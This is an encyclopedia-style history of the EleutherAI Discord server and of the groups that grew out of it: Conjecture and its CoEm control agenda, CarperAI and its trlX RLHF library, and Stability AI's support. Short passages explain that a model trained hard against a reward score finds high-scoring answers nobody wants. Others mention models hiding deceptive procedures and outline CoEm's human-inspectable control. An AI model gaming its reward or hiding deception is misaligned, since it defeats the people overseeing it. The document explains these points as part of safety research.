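# People and organizations that came out of the EleutherAI Discord

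## How the EleutherAI server worked and why members left

EleutherAI is an AI research group that began in July 2020 as a public server on the chat platform Discord. Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black founded it for volunteers who wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, a text-generating system that OpenAI had just described in a paper but kept on its own machines. Over the next two years, the volunteers released a large training dataset and a series of language models, each bigger than the last. Many of these volunteers then left to found organizations or join AI companies, and in early 2023 those who remained set up a non-profit, the EleutherAI Institute. The server is still open. EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff in November 2026, according to its website, and they still run their projects on the server with a dozen or so regular volunteers.

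### The ideas behind the project

GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It stores what it has learned in 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that turn input into output. OpenAI did not publish the weights. It sold access through an interface that takes in text and returns text, and it licensed the model itself only to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's early 2021 article *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*.

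An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Researchers with paid access to GPT-3 could collect its answers, but with a model's weights they can also look inside the network, change it and retrain it. Interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, is hardly possible without the weights. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, value interpretability because they hope to find a deceptive or otherwise harmful procedure inside a model before it shows in the model's behavior. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who became one of the project's leaders, later told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's secrecy was stifling research on what models like GPT-3 could do and where they failed.

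Another technique that recurs in the history of the server's members is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A network that predicts text does not necessarily give helpful answers, and RLHF trains it to give answers that people prefer. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. Researchers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They usually model the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores, and adjust the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. They usually add a penalty for moving far from its earlier behavior, because the score is imperfect and a model trained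 hard enough to maximize it will find answers that score highly but that nobody wants.

### From a chat message to GPT-NeoX-20B

Leahy made the original suggestion on someone else's Discord server, and he told VentureBeat that it was "something of a joke". EleutherAI (2021), a retrospective on the group's first year, quotes another member who wanted "this but unironically". Leahy had once tried to replicate GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, and still had free use of many TPUs, Google's own AI chips, through a Google research program. The founders did not expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had time. They opened their own server after their talk of the project filled the host server's channels.

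Anyone could join the EleutherAI server. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that it had no formal membership and that most of the early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Someone with a question usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited helpers in the chat. Once the plan was firm enough, they asked for some of the group's pooled computing power and perhaps a dedicated channel. Nearly all of this happened in writing and in public, so newcomers could read months of past decisions before offering to help.

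A language model needs text to learn from, and OpenAI had not released the text it used to train GPT-3, so the volunteers assembled their own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents and computer code. The paper lists what each of its twelve authors contributed. Gao led the project and wrote the main code, while Biderman coordinated and ran the data analysis. Many of the others handled a source or two each. Travis Hoppe, for instance, processed court opinions and biomedical abstracts, and Anish Thite processed comment threads from the website Hacker News. Laurence Golding, a web developer, wrote the code that removed duplicates. Golding was bored, found the server through a Reddit post, and spent the next month scraping and cleaning data.

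To test the mixture, the team trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile and on two datasets drawn from Common Crawl, the web scrape most labs relied on. The models trained on the Pile did better on every part of it, as expected, and also did better on outside tests. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that five of the 22 sources, including YouTube subtitles, did not comply with the terms of service of the sites they came from, and that the people who wrote the text had no chance to consent.

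The paper went online on New Year's Day 2021, and a day later the group announced a new source of computing power. The team had estimated that training a model of GPT-3's size would take more than two years, even with Leahy's large supply of TPUs. CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also sold cloud computing, offered the use of its GPUs, the graphics processors on which most labs train, for free. It wanted a model that its customers could use. In return for the GPUs, it asked the volunteers to thank it prominently, compress the finished model into a smaller one that would be cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

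A global chip shortage delayed the hardware, and in the meantime the volunteers released smaller models trained on the TPUs. GPT-Neo came in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The volunteers regarded it as practice and left it on their hard drives for months before releasing it in March 2021. The attention it got surprised them. In June, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

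The CoreWeave cluster had 96 GPUs in twelve servers. The new model, described in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), was too big for one GPU, so the team split each copy across the eight GPUs of one server. They trained twelve copies at the same time on different text and combined the updates after each step. This kept the heaviest traffic between GPUs inside each server, where connections are fastest.

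Running all this in spare time caused problems. The volunteers wanted to keep snapshots of the model from every stage of training but had set aside too little storage, and the run crashed more than once because they forgot to move the old files. They also found a coding mistake in the network's design when it was too late to start again, though small-scale tests suggested that it did no harm. They had planned to finish at the end of 2021, after one pass through the Pile, but the model was still improving, so they continued into a second pass and stopped in late January. Under the terms in EleutherAI's *Announcing 20B* (2022), CoreWeave and a partner could offer the model first, through their own hosted service. A week later, on February 9, anyone could download the weights under a license that allows commercial use.

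GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, so the volunteers never reached their original target. But it was the largest model of its kind that anyone could download. It did better than FairSeq 13B, its nearest open rival, on 22 of 32 tests, worse on four and about the same on six.

### What contributors got out of it

No one needed a degree in machine learning to become one of that paper's 17 authors. Eric Hallahan, its third author, was an undergraduate who had meant only to hang around, but within about five months he was helping to build the training code and writing papers. Shivanshu Purohit credited friends from the server with his first stable job. Wes Brown first encountered EleutherAI's work by using GPT-Neo, then helped with the network for the CoreWeave cluster, and ended up with a new career in machine-learning infrastructure. Phang and colleagues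 wrote that they had seen people with little background in computer science become core contributors, or lead projects, within weeks.

EleutherAI published these stories about itself, and they are unlikely to include people who joined and drifted away. The group's output is easier to check. Phang and colleagues listed the 800GB Pile, a widely used toolkit for testing language models, and the GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX models, each the largest publicly available English model of its type when it was released. In a March 2023 preface to its second retrospective, EleutherAI counted 28 papers, dozens of models and 10 codebases from the previous 18 months. The paper count is loose because it includes any paper that members contributed to, including one led by another open collaboration, BigScience, and one on protein folding in which EleutherAI says it played a minor role.

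### Alignment on the server

Phang and colleagues thought that alignment set the server apart from comparable open groups such as BigScience and LAION, where they saw little or no technical work on it. Members used one part of the server to discuss alignment in depth, comment on new papers and run reading groups for beginners. In its full second retrospective, EleutherAI described a reading group that worked through a modified version of a course by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, and another on interpretability, whose members found researchers who had written new papers and had them present their work. Some members won prizes or honorable mentions in a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Members also discussed more abstract questions, such as how an agent should choose when the possible outcomes are infinitely good. Purohit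 wrote that he had focused on AI safety for the first time because of the server.

In its 2021 retrospective, the group wrote that safety research had always been a primary motivation. The project began as a joke, which makes that claim a little awkward, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of the reasoning came before the decision to build a model. Either way, the group had to explain why people who said they feared advanced AI were giving away the means to build it.

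### The dispute over releasing models

The main objection to releasing data, code and weights openly is that it gives a head start to everyone who wants to build the next model. That speeds up the arrival of very powerful AI systems and leaves less time to learn how to align them, which nobody yet knows how to do. Nora Belrose, who joined the server's interpretability work later and disagreed with the objection, described another worry among alignment researchers, that AI advances would fall into the wrong hands. Gao and colleagues acknowledged in the Pile paper that the dataset "could potentially accelerate AI timelines", but argued that halting development was close to impossible and that researchers could solve alignment only by experimenting.

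EleutherAI made its fuller case for releasing models in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. It argued that some safety research requires the weights of a large model because certain abilities appear only at scale, and that GPT-3 had existed long enough to show that models of its size were not catastrophic. It attributed more than 99% of the damage to OpenAI's own paper, which showed everyone with money that enlarging a known design was enough. It also argued that withholding models would not protect public debate from machine-written propaganda, because troll farms were cheap. The group said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters. Black and colleagues added that the companies pushing AI hardest already had better models, so a release would mostly help people with less money and equipment.

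Much of this argument depends on the claim that the damage was already done, and the 99% figure is a guess. The figure is also about the idea of scaling, and building a working model takes more than the idea. EleutherAI needed a year and a half and a donated cluster to reach 20 billion parameters, and anyone who downloaded the resulting model avoided that work. Some of them were businesses. NovelAI, a commercial storytelling product, ran on EleutherAI's models, and from the start CoreWeave had wanted a model to serve to customers.

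Black and colleagues cited seven studies that earlier public releases had made possible on the limits and ethics of language models, including work on how much of their training text models memorize. EleutherAI deserves credit for only some of these, since at least one dates from 2020, before it had released any model. By the time of the second retrospective, nobody had made a serious request for the partly trained snapshots of GPT-NeoX-20B, which the volunteers had worked hard to save for research. The releases probably helped outside researchers, but less than the founders hoped. They plausibly made little difference to the leading labs, but it is much less clear that this is true for everyone else. Black and colleagues themselves wrote that their argument depended on the particular circumstances of this release.

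### Why members left

Volunteers had always been hard to keep. Phang and colleagues admitted that people would start a project enthusiastically, then do less and less, deliver late, or not deliver at all. After GPT-NeoX-20B came out, leaders left too. Leahy and Black left to run the alignment company Conjecture, Louis Castricato started CarperAI to work on RLHF, and Gao and Wang went to OpenAI. Between April and July 2022, the server was so quiet that the remaining members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. People wanted to be where the activity was, so each departure gave others a reason to work elsewhere. Because many of its alignment researchers had gone to Conjecture and OpenAI, the group was poorly placed to do alignment research beyond interpretability.

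Leahy wrote in his farewell message that AI was advancing rapidly, that alignment was far from solved, and that EleutherAI had given him the skills and friendships to take the next step somewhere else. The second retrospective also cites this urgency, and adds that it is difficult to get people to do boring work without paying them. Biderman, who turned down offers from AI companies, came to much the same view. Members were learning skills on the server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and were then asked to use them for free.

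When EleutherAI announced its non-profit in March 2023, it wrote that many core members had moved on to jobs or to organizations of their own. It said the biggest obstacle to getting more done was that most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge AI research on top of a forty-hour working week.

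## Conjecture, from its founding in 2022 to its close in 2026

Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded Conjecture, a London company, with Gabriel Alfour when they left the EleutherAI server. They wanted to do alignment research with paid staff and investors' money. The company tried several kinds of research at once in its first year, then concentrated on Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), a proposal to build AI from bounded parts that reason in ways people can follow. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending.

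### Founders, investors and legal form

Alfour came from cryptocurrency, where he had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that worked on the core software of the Tezos blockchain, so he knew more about managing a company than his co-founders did. In its founding announcement of April 8, 2022, Conjecture (2022) described its founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni and former independent researchers, such as Adam Shimi. It gave no full list, so it is hard to say how many employees came from the server.

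Conjecture's *Our Story* dates the company's founding to March 2022. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published anonymously in 2023, dates it to late 2021 and says the company had four employees then. Both may be right if the founders were already working together before the company formally opened.

The founders made Conjecture a for-profit company with products because they thought this would let them raise money quickly and still leave them free to spend it on alignment. They argued that the more investors they appealed to, the easier it would be to pick ones who supported the mission. They kept complete control of the company. Their backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange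 FTX collapsed in November 2022.

The announcement did not give the amount invested. The anonymous critics put it at roughly $10 million for 2022 and knew of no later round. A figure of $25 million also circulates, but the $10 million figure has better support because Conjecture read the critics' draft and did not dispute it. This is weak confirmation, since the company declined to answer the draft line by line.

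### The first research program

In one early project, Conjecture looked for a better unit than the neuron for describing neural networks. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. When such a neuron is active, researchers learn little about what the network has recognized.

Black, Lee Sharkey and their colleagues looked at regions of inputs instead. In many networks, a neuron outputs max(0, w·x + b), which is a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, whichever is larger. For any input x, each neuron is therefore either on, passing its sum along, or off, contributing nothing. All the inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons form a region, within which the whole network reduces to one linear formula, y = Ax + c. A different pattern gives a different A and c. The regions have flat sides, which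 makes each one a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Two neurons can divide the inputs into as many as four regions, and each further neuron can at most double the number.

The researchers hoped that a region would have a single meaning even where a neuron had several. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, reported that polysemanticity was lower at the level of polytopes. But they called the practical value of the result "negligible", because it did not offer a better way to interpret a network. Part of the difficulty is that there are too many regions to examine one at a time.

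A second project was about how to think of models like GPT-3. Two people who wrote together under the name janus proposed that a language model is better understood as a simulator than as an agent with a goal, which is how alignment researchers had often imagined a future AI. A simulator can produce many characters, or "simulacra", depending on the prompt. If the prompt is the start of a detective story, the model writes what the detective does next. The detective wants to catch the murderer, but that does not mean the model wants anything. This matters for safety because the same model can produce a helpful character or a malicious one, and studying one character shows little about the others.

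Shimi ran the third project, an incubator called Refine that was meant to produce independent researchers with agendas radically different from existing ones. Five people took part in 2022. Most of them said afterwards that the main benefit was getting to know the field and its hard problems. Leahy and colleagues concluded that Refine had failed to generate new agendas, and they did not plan another round.

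The company also adopted a secrecy policy that was almost the opposite of the server's open habits. Conjecture kept research private by default and, before publishing anything, reviewed whether it could help others build more powerful AI. It published the policy in July 2022 and made it binding on all employees. Staff did not necessarily know about projects other than their own, and only Leahy had access to everything. The founders hoped other organizations would publicly commit to similar policies, but none had by November. Leahy's critics pointed out that employees who could not see most of the company's work were badly placed to object to it.

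### What the founders thought had failed

In the retrospective, Leahy and colleagues wrote that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem", and that their attempts to coordinate with others had not slowed the growth of AI capabilities relative to safety. The simulators post took months and was popular, but experienced researchers already had their own intuitions about language models and did not find it helpful. The polytope work also took too long, partly because the team kept polishing it.

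Some of the polishing was for funders. The founders had spent much of their time seeking money from the charities and donors who usually pay for alignment research, and for a few months had shaped their research so those funders could easily understand it. They raised less than they wanted. In hindsight they thought they should have built products earlier and gone to venture capitalists. They then set up a product team, promised not to train models beyond the state of the art for its products, and switched from long research projects to much shorter cycles.

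Readers were less critical of Conjecture than its own retrospective was. Ben Pace, who had met the team in California, commented that it was more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected, though he thought that products sounded "potentially like the beginning of the end". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that the work had not reached the core of the problem, but he was pleased that the company would publish rougher results sooner.

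The faster approach did produce a useful short study of sparse autoencoders, which Sharkey led in late 2022. These are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern has only one meaning, since a single neuron often has several. Over the next two years sparse autoencoders became one of the most popular tools in interpretability. Other groups were working on similar ideas, so Conjecture deserves only part of the credit. By the time the method became popular, the company had turned to CoEm, and Sharkey and many of its other interpretability researchers had left.

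### The anonymous critique of 2023

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* had two authors, who described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, from which Conjecture recruited heavily. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing it would harm them professionally.

They judged that all of Conjecture's published research combined would not meet the standard of a single workshop paper. They wrote that the posts did not make clear which claims rested on evidence and which were guesses, and that the evidence given looked cherry-picked. They thought the simulators post helped newcomers but contained little that was new apart from some bold speculation without much support, such as the suggestion that a model which took on the character of a superintelligent AI would actually be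 superintelligent.

The critics also objected to Conjecture's strategy. The company had grown to at least 22 people before finding a line of research worth expanding, and a large team is harder to redirect. As far as the critics knew, most of its investors had little interest in alignment, and they would eventually expect profits. If a product based on language models succeeded, competitors could copy it with better models, and Conjecture would then have to train stronger models itself or buy them from the companies it was criticizing. The critics advised people to work almost anywhere else in AI safety, and funders to hold back until Conjecture had stronger governance.

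Their most serious charges were about Leahy's conduct. They wrote that he told investors the company was very interested in products, although its main focus was safety, and that Conjecture had overstated its standing in the field to government officials. They relied on sources they could not name for both claims. They also brought up Leahy's attempt to replicate GPT-2 as a student in 2019. He had announced that he succeeded, but his model turned out to be weaker than the smallest version of GPT-2, and he later explained publicly that he had measured it incorrectly.

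Conjecture called the document "a hit piece". Its leaders agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already written so. They objected that the critics attacked strategies the company had dropped and relied on private conversations described too vaguely to answer. They also accused the critics of using confidential discussions held with funders in August 2022. The critics replied that more than 90% of the piece came from public information and their own views. Conjecture's leaders thought the real quarrel was about strategy, since they had criticized effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote that anyone who cared about slowing the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence.

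One commenter, who also had doubts about CoEm, thought the critics were much too confident for outsiders. He argued that a group looking for a rare big success will fail many times first, and that it makes more sense to judge how the group works than what it has found so far. He knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of the sparse autoencoder work, and he had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was direct with investors about his motives. Another commenter asked how anyone could decide what to fund if early results did not count. The critics added that $10 million and twenty people were a lot to devote to speculation, and that the Alignment Research Center's theory team, which they rated more highly, had three people.

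The critics and the founders mostly agreed about the quality of Conjecture's research, although the critics underrated the sparse autoencoder work. The charges about investors and officials are much harder to assess, because they depend on unnamed people and the commenter's sources contradicted some of the charges.

### How CoEm was supposed to work

Leahy and Alfour began developing CoEm in the summer of 2022. By early 2024 the company was "all in" on it, Leahy wrote in *Conjecture* (2024), a post marking the company's second anniversary. He thought nobody had a solution to alignment, so the company was working on an easier part of it that he called control, which meant building an AI that has known limits and does exactly what people tell it to do. He proposed CoEm as a way to do this.

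A bounded system is one whose builders know in advance what it can and cannot do. Developers of ordinary language models have to run tests after training to find out what the models can do, and they may miss an ability that nobody tests for. CoEm was also meant to produce systems that reach their answers the way humans do. According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, an online explainer, a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A person could then follow its reasoning and spot a mistake.

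The developers would first divide a task into simple building blocks. They would then train a language model further on examples of each block, many of them artificial, and surround it with ordinary software until it performed the block without error. They would join the blocks to carry out larger tasks. Leahy conceded that the result might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but said it would do ten simple tasks in order every time.

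The demand for perfect accuracy makes sense because errors compound when the blocks are joined. If each step succeeds with probability p and the errors are independent, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a ten-step chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. At 99%, a ten-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step chain only about 37%.

*Conjecture*, a roadmap published in December (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), gave a worked example from other researchers, a system called Voyager. In it, GPT-4 plays the building game Minecraft entirely by writing short programs, called skills, that act in the game. Once a skill works, later skills can reuse it. To make a chest, one skill might chop wood, another might turn the wood into planks, and a third might call those two and assemble the chest. A person can read the third program and see everything it will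 do. They can also stop it while it runs, or look through the record afterwards to find the step that failed.

If developers instead trained one large network to play the game with a keyboard and mouse, it might also learn to make chests. But nobody could tell from its weights how it made them or what else it could do. If it failed, the developers could train it on more examples, which might fix the problem but might also break something else. In a system like Voyager, they can correct one skill without changing the rest.

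Voyager also showed how the approach can go wrong. It began with sensible skills such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre" but later wrote clumsy near-duplicates, including "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Leahy and Alfour recognized that a large collection like this would soon become too messy for anyone to check. They did not really resolve the further difficulty that GPT-4 still writes the skills and nobody understands how GPT-4 works. The method keeps GPT-4 from controlling the agent directly and gives people something to inspect, but this helps only if they can keep up with the inspection. Individually harmless programs can also do harm when combined.

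In 2023 the anonymous critics had complained that Conjecture was withholding technical details outsiders needed to judge CoEm. The roadmap gave more detail, but it also made CoEm look further away, because Leahy and Alfour now presented it as the last of five phases in a plan for what they called "cognitive software". By this they meant programs for tasks that one could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but could not program in ordinary code.

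The first phase was Tactics, an online platform that handled databases, logins and other chores for people building AI applications. The second was CTAC, a programming language with built-in access to language models. Leahy and Alfour wanted it to include commands that ordinary languages lack, such as one that would check a program's recent steps and pause it for a human if something seemed wrong. They described CTAC as an early proof of concept. The third phase was to combine many simple programs without letting them become disordered, as Voyager's skills had.

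The fourth was to teach models harder skills one at a time, checking after each one what the model had learned and undoing that training if it had learned something unwanted. Ideally this would start from an "empty" language model, trained on patterns of reasoning but no facts, so that its developers would know where every fact in it came from. Conjecture could not afford to train one, so it worked on adding knowledge to existing models instead, and could not know everything they already contained.

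Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had already done a fair amount of work on the last two phases. They mostly offered the public a set of tools for programmers. The tools might have made AI applications easier to check, but they were far from a general-purpose AI that people could control. CoEm did not become an established way of building such systems.

### The close, and where people went

Leahy announced the end of Conjecture in a March 2026 retrospective and joined ControlAI, which he had previously advised. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists him as US Executive Director and describes his work as policy. He has briefed officials in countries including the United States, Britain and Canada on the risk that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

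His earlier work suggests why he made the change. Conjecture's founders at first doubted that AI developers could coordinate, but changed their minds within eight months. In 2023 Leahy signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and he spoke at the first AI Safety Summit that November. In 2024 he and Alfour, with Shimi, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti, wrote *The Compendium*, a long argument about the race to build AI that matches or exceeds people. If nobody knew how to align a superintelligence and CoEm would take years, a ban was the obvious thing to work on in the meantime.

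Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, founded and runs ControlAI. More than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign, according to *Andrea Miotti*, published by ControlAI. Sharkey later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. It is unclear whether either was active on the EleutherAI server before joining Conjecture.

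## CarperAI, the EleutherAI Institute and the role of Stability AI

Conjecture relied on venture capital, while CarperAI and the EleutherAI Institute got much of their early help from Stability AI. This London startup became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a free model that makes images from text. CarperAI was a lab for preference learning, which means training models on people's choices between answers. It lasted less than two years. The institute also had other backers and is still running.

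### How CarperAI began

Louis Castricato worked on preference learning in a channel on the server before he had a lab. For a project called CARP, his team collected stories and editors' critiques of them, and trained a model to connect the two. The model could then rank stories much as people did. He described the work in Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, recorded in February 2024, and said the result held only for a narrow, carefully built test set.

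By the end of 2021 Castricato had finished a preference-learning project and found a single Discord channel too small. OpenAI then introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions, and Castricato noticed that nobody was building an open equivalent. He set up CarperAI in the spring of 2022 to build one. Within about eight months the lab had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers, according to EleutherAI.

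It is not entirely clear who owned CarperAI. Its announcement described it as a lab within the EleutherAI research collective and called EleutherAI its "parent org". Raza Habib, who ran the partner company Humanloop, called it "a subsidiary of Stability" in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*. Habib was probably closer to the legal position, because EleutherAI did not incorporate until early 2023 and could hardly have owned anything in 2022. Castricato has spoken of his time "at Stability", and three of his colleagues listed both CarperAI and Stability AI as employers. Stability seems to have paid many of the wages, although the people and the open way of working came from the EleutherAI Discord.

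### The open model CarperAI planned

In October 2022, CarperAI announced that it would train and release the first open model similar to OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI had found that people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to answers from a model a hundred times larger trained without it, but it kept the RLHF model closed, as it had GPT-3. CarperAI argued that academics and small companies needed a model they could download, and that RLHF made a model less likely to spread misinformation or repeat social biases. This second argument concerned a more everyday kind of safety than the control of superintelligent AI that worried Leahy.

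The model was to have 70 billion parameters, and Habib wrote that CarperAI would train it from scratch on Stability's supercomputer with a "chinchilla-optimal" dataset. The term refers to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model whose developers had worked out how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger network and more text. Their result works out to about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, or about 1.4 trillion tokens for this model. GPT-NeoX-20B had been trained on 400 billion tokens.

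EleutherAI and the startup Multi were to do the training. Humanloop and the data-labeling company Scale AI would collect people's judgments of the answers, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, would distribute the result. Funding seemed to be available, since TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* reported that Stability had announced a $101 million funding round two days earlier.

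There is no sign that the partners ever finished this model. In April 2023 Stability AI released StableVicuna, a much smaller chatbot with 13 billion parameters. Duy Phung of CarperAI trained it, starting from Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had built from Meta's LLaMA model. Stability billed StableVicuna as the first large open-source chatbot trained with RLHF, but it was less open than the model planned in 2022. Stability published only the differences between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so users had to apply to Meta for LLaMA's weights and add the two together. StableVicuna also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, which had generated nearly 490,000 of the example answers it was trained on.

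### The trlX library

CarperAI's most useful product was trlX, a free code library for RLHF, which it released shortly before announcing the big model. In *trlX*, a paper for the language-technology conference EMNLP, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) wrote that a lack of open code and data had kept academics from doing much research on RLHF. Other open libraries existed, including trl, which had inspired trlX, but they were less suited to very large models.

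The library's main training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It handles the last stage of RLHF, in which the language model learns to write answers that score well, and it limits how much the model can change at each step. For a prompt x and an answer y, it tries to maximize

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the score, π(y|x) is the model's current probability of giving the answer, and π₀(y|x) is its probability before RLHF. The second term is the usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its strength. Havrilla and colleagues used a β of 0.005 in their main experiments, but still had to stop training early to keep the model's scores from rising without its answers improving.

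PPO needs a lot of memory because the computer has to hold the model in training, its original version and the reward model at once. It is also slow, since writing the answers can take ten times as long as learning from them. So trlX also offered implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from a fixed set of answers that people have already compared. The researchers gave each preferred answer a reward of +1 and each rejected one −1. From these, the model learns to estimate Q, the reward it can expect if it picks a particular next fragment of text, and V, the reward it can expect from that point in general. When it writes, it makes fragments that look better than average more likely by multiplying each fragment's usual probability by e^(k(Q − V)), where k is a chosen strength, and rescaling the results to add up to one.

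ILQL does not need a reward model. Havrilla and colleagues tried using one to label the answers and got worse results than with labels of +1 and −1, probably because the reward model sometimes ranked the worse answer higher.

trlX could train models too large for one GPU by dividing the work among several. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the network on different GPUs, which pass results from one to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside a layer, and sequence parallelism splits the text. The team took much of the code for this from EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and NVIDIA's NeMo-Megatron. They used it to train models of up to 70 billion parameters, a scale they called unprecedented for open-source RLHF.

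People with less equipment could save memory by training only part of a model. On the simple task of writing text with positive sentiment, freezing about half the layers saved nearly half the memory on larger models without lowering the best score. Another option was LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. With LoRA, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained only 0.03% of its parameters and used a third of the memory. For ILQL on GPT-NeoX-20B, training with LoRA reached almost the same best score in 28 minutes on 16 GPUs, compared with 156 minutes on 32 GPUs without it.

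Havrilla and colleagues found that trlX was a little slower than Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat on small models. With a 6.7-billion-parameter model, trlX processed 0.41 examples per second on each GPU and DeepSpeed-Chat processed 0.44. trlX was also slower on the largest models, but that comparison is not very informative because DeepSpeed-Chat was using LoRA and trlX was training far more parameters.

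The team checked the quality of the training by repeating two well-known RLHF projects, OpenAI's on summarizing Reddit posts and Anthropic's on helpful dialogue. They compared each model with one of the same size that had only learned to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). People preferred the PPO model's summaries more than 70% of the time at 6 and 20 billion parameters. In dialogue, PPO and ILQL each won at least 60% of comparisons at every size, down to 160 million parameters. These results suggest that the code worked and that small models could benefit too. They do not show that a small model trained this way would beat a larger one, because every comparison was between models of the same size.

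The researchers also measured the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities when developers train a model to be helpful. GPT-NeoX-20B answered 25.9% of questions correctly on the trivia test TriviaQA before this training and only 4.1% after supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to RLHF with PPO, it still answered 22.7% correctly. At least with this data, most of the loss therefore came from supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. However, only the larger models could learn without supervised fine-tuning.

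### What happened to trlX and its makers

trlX became a reference point for later tools more than a tool that people kept using. NVIDIA's *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) called it and two similar libraries an excellent starting point, then aimed at training on more than a thousand GPUs. By that time many researchers were moving from PPO to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The description of trlX on GitHub, where the code is still available, lists only PPO and ILQL. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the paper.

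CarperAI probably stopped working as a lab in the second half of 2023. The trlX paper of that December still listed Castricato under CarperAI, but *trlX* (Castricato, 2023), a short abstract for a workshop at the same conference, gave only EleutherAI as his affiliation. In February 2024 he told Interconnects that he had been a research scientist at EleutherAI for about six months, so he moved there around August 2023.

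By then he was building another company, SynthLabs, with Nathan Lile, whom he had worked with at EleutherAI. McNulty (2024) reported in *Founders Feature* that Microsoft's venture fund and another investor led its first funding round in March 2024. SynthLabs worked with EleutherAI to add preference learning to the GPT-NeoX code, so some of CarperAI's purpose survived. SynthLabs sold tools for checking and improving a model's behavior. Castricato said companies and researchers meant very different things by alignment, and that a company wanted a model that served its business, followed the law and did not embarrass it.

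In 2025 he left this field and his doctorate at Brown University to start Overworld, which uses an AI model to generate video-game worlds as the player moves through them. He told the Associated Press that research on language models was now "just applications" (Fortune, *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots*, 2026). Shahbuland Matiana, another of trlX's developers, joined him at Overworld. CarperAI gave its members experience in a technique that matters to alignment, but its founder did not stay in safety research.

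### What Stability AI gave, and its money trouble

Stability first became interested in the server because of its image work. OpenAI had released CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, and members of the server used it to steer image generators toward whatever a user typed. In July 2021 OpenAI published image models that it thought could produce only a limited range of subjects. Within six days, Katherine Crowson had combined them with CLIP to generate pictures from almost any text. Methods like this gave artists a free alternative to systems that cost millions of dollars to train.

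Stability then hired most of the people on the server who had experience with such models. It let them publish their work openly, and some kept collaborating with old friends, but EleutherAI wrote that the hiring gradually moved image research off the server. Stability also helped revive the server in the second half of 2022, when Stella Biderman was trying to restart projects there and find members paid part-time work. EleutherAI called the company's support for this "critical".

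Forbes reported in July 2023 that Stability AI was struggling to pay wages and payroll taxes, and that Amazon had threatened to cut off its servers over unpaid bills, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). That autumn the company held early talks about a sale. Fortune (2024) reported that its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, stepped down in March 2024 after investors had pressed management about the company's finances.

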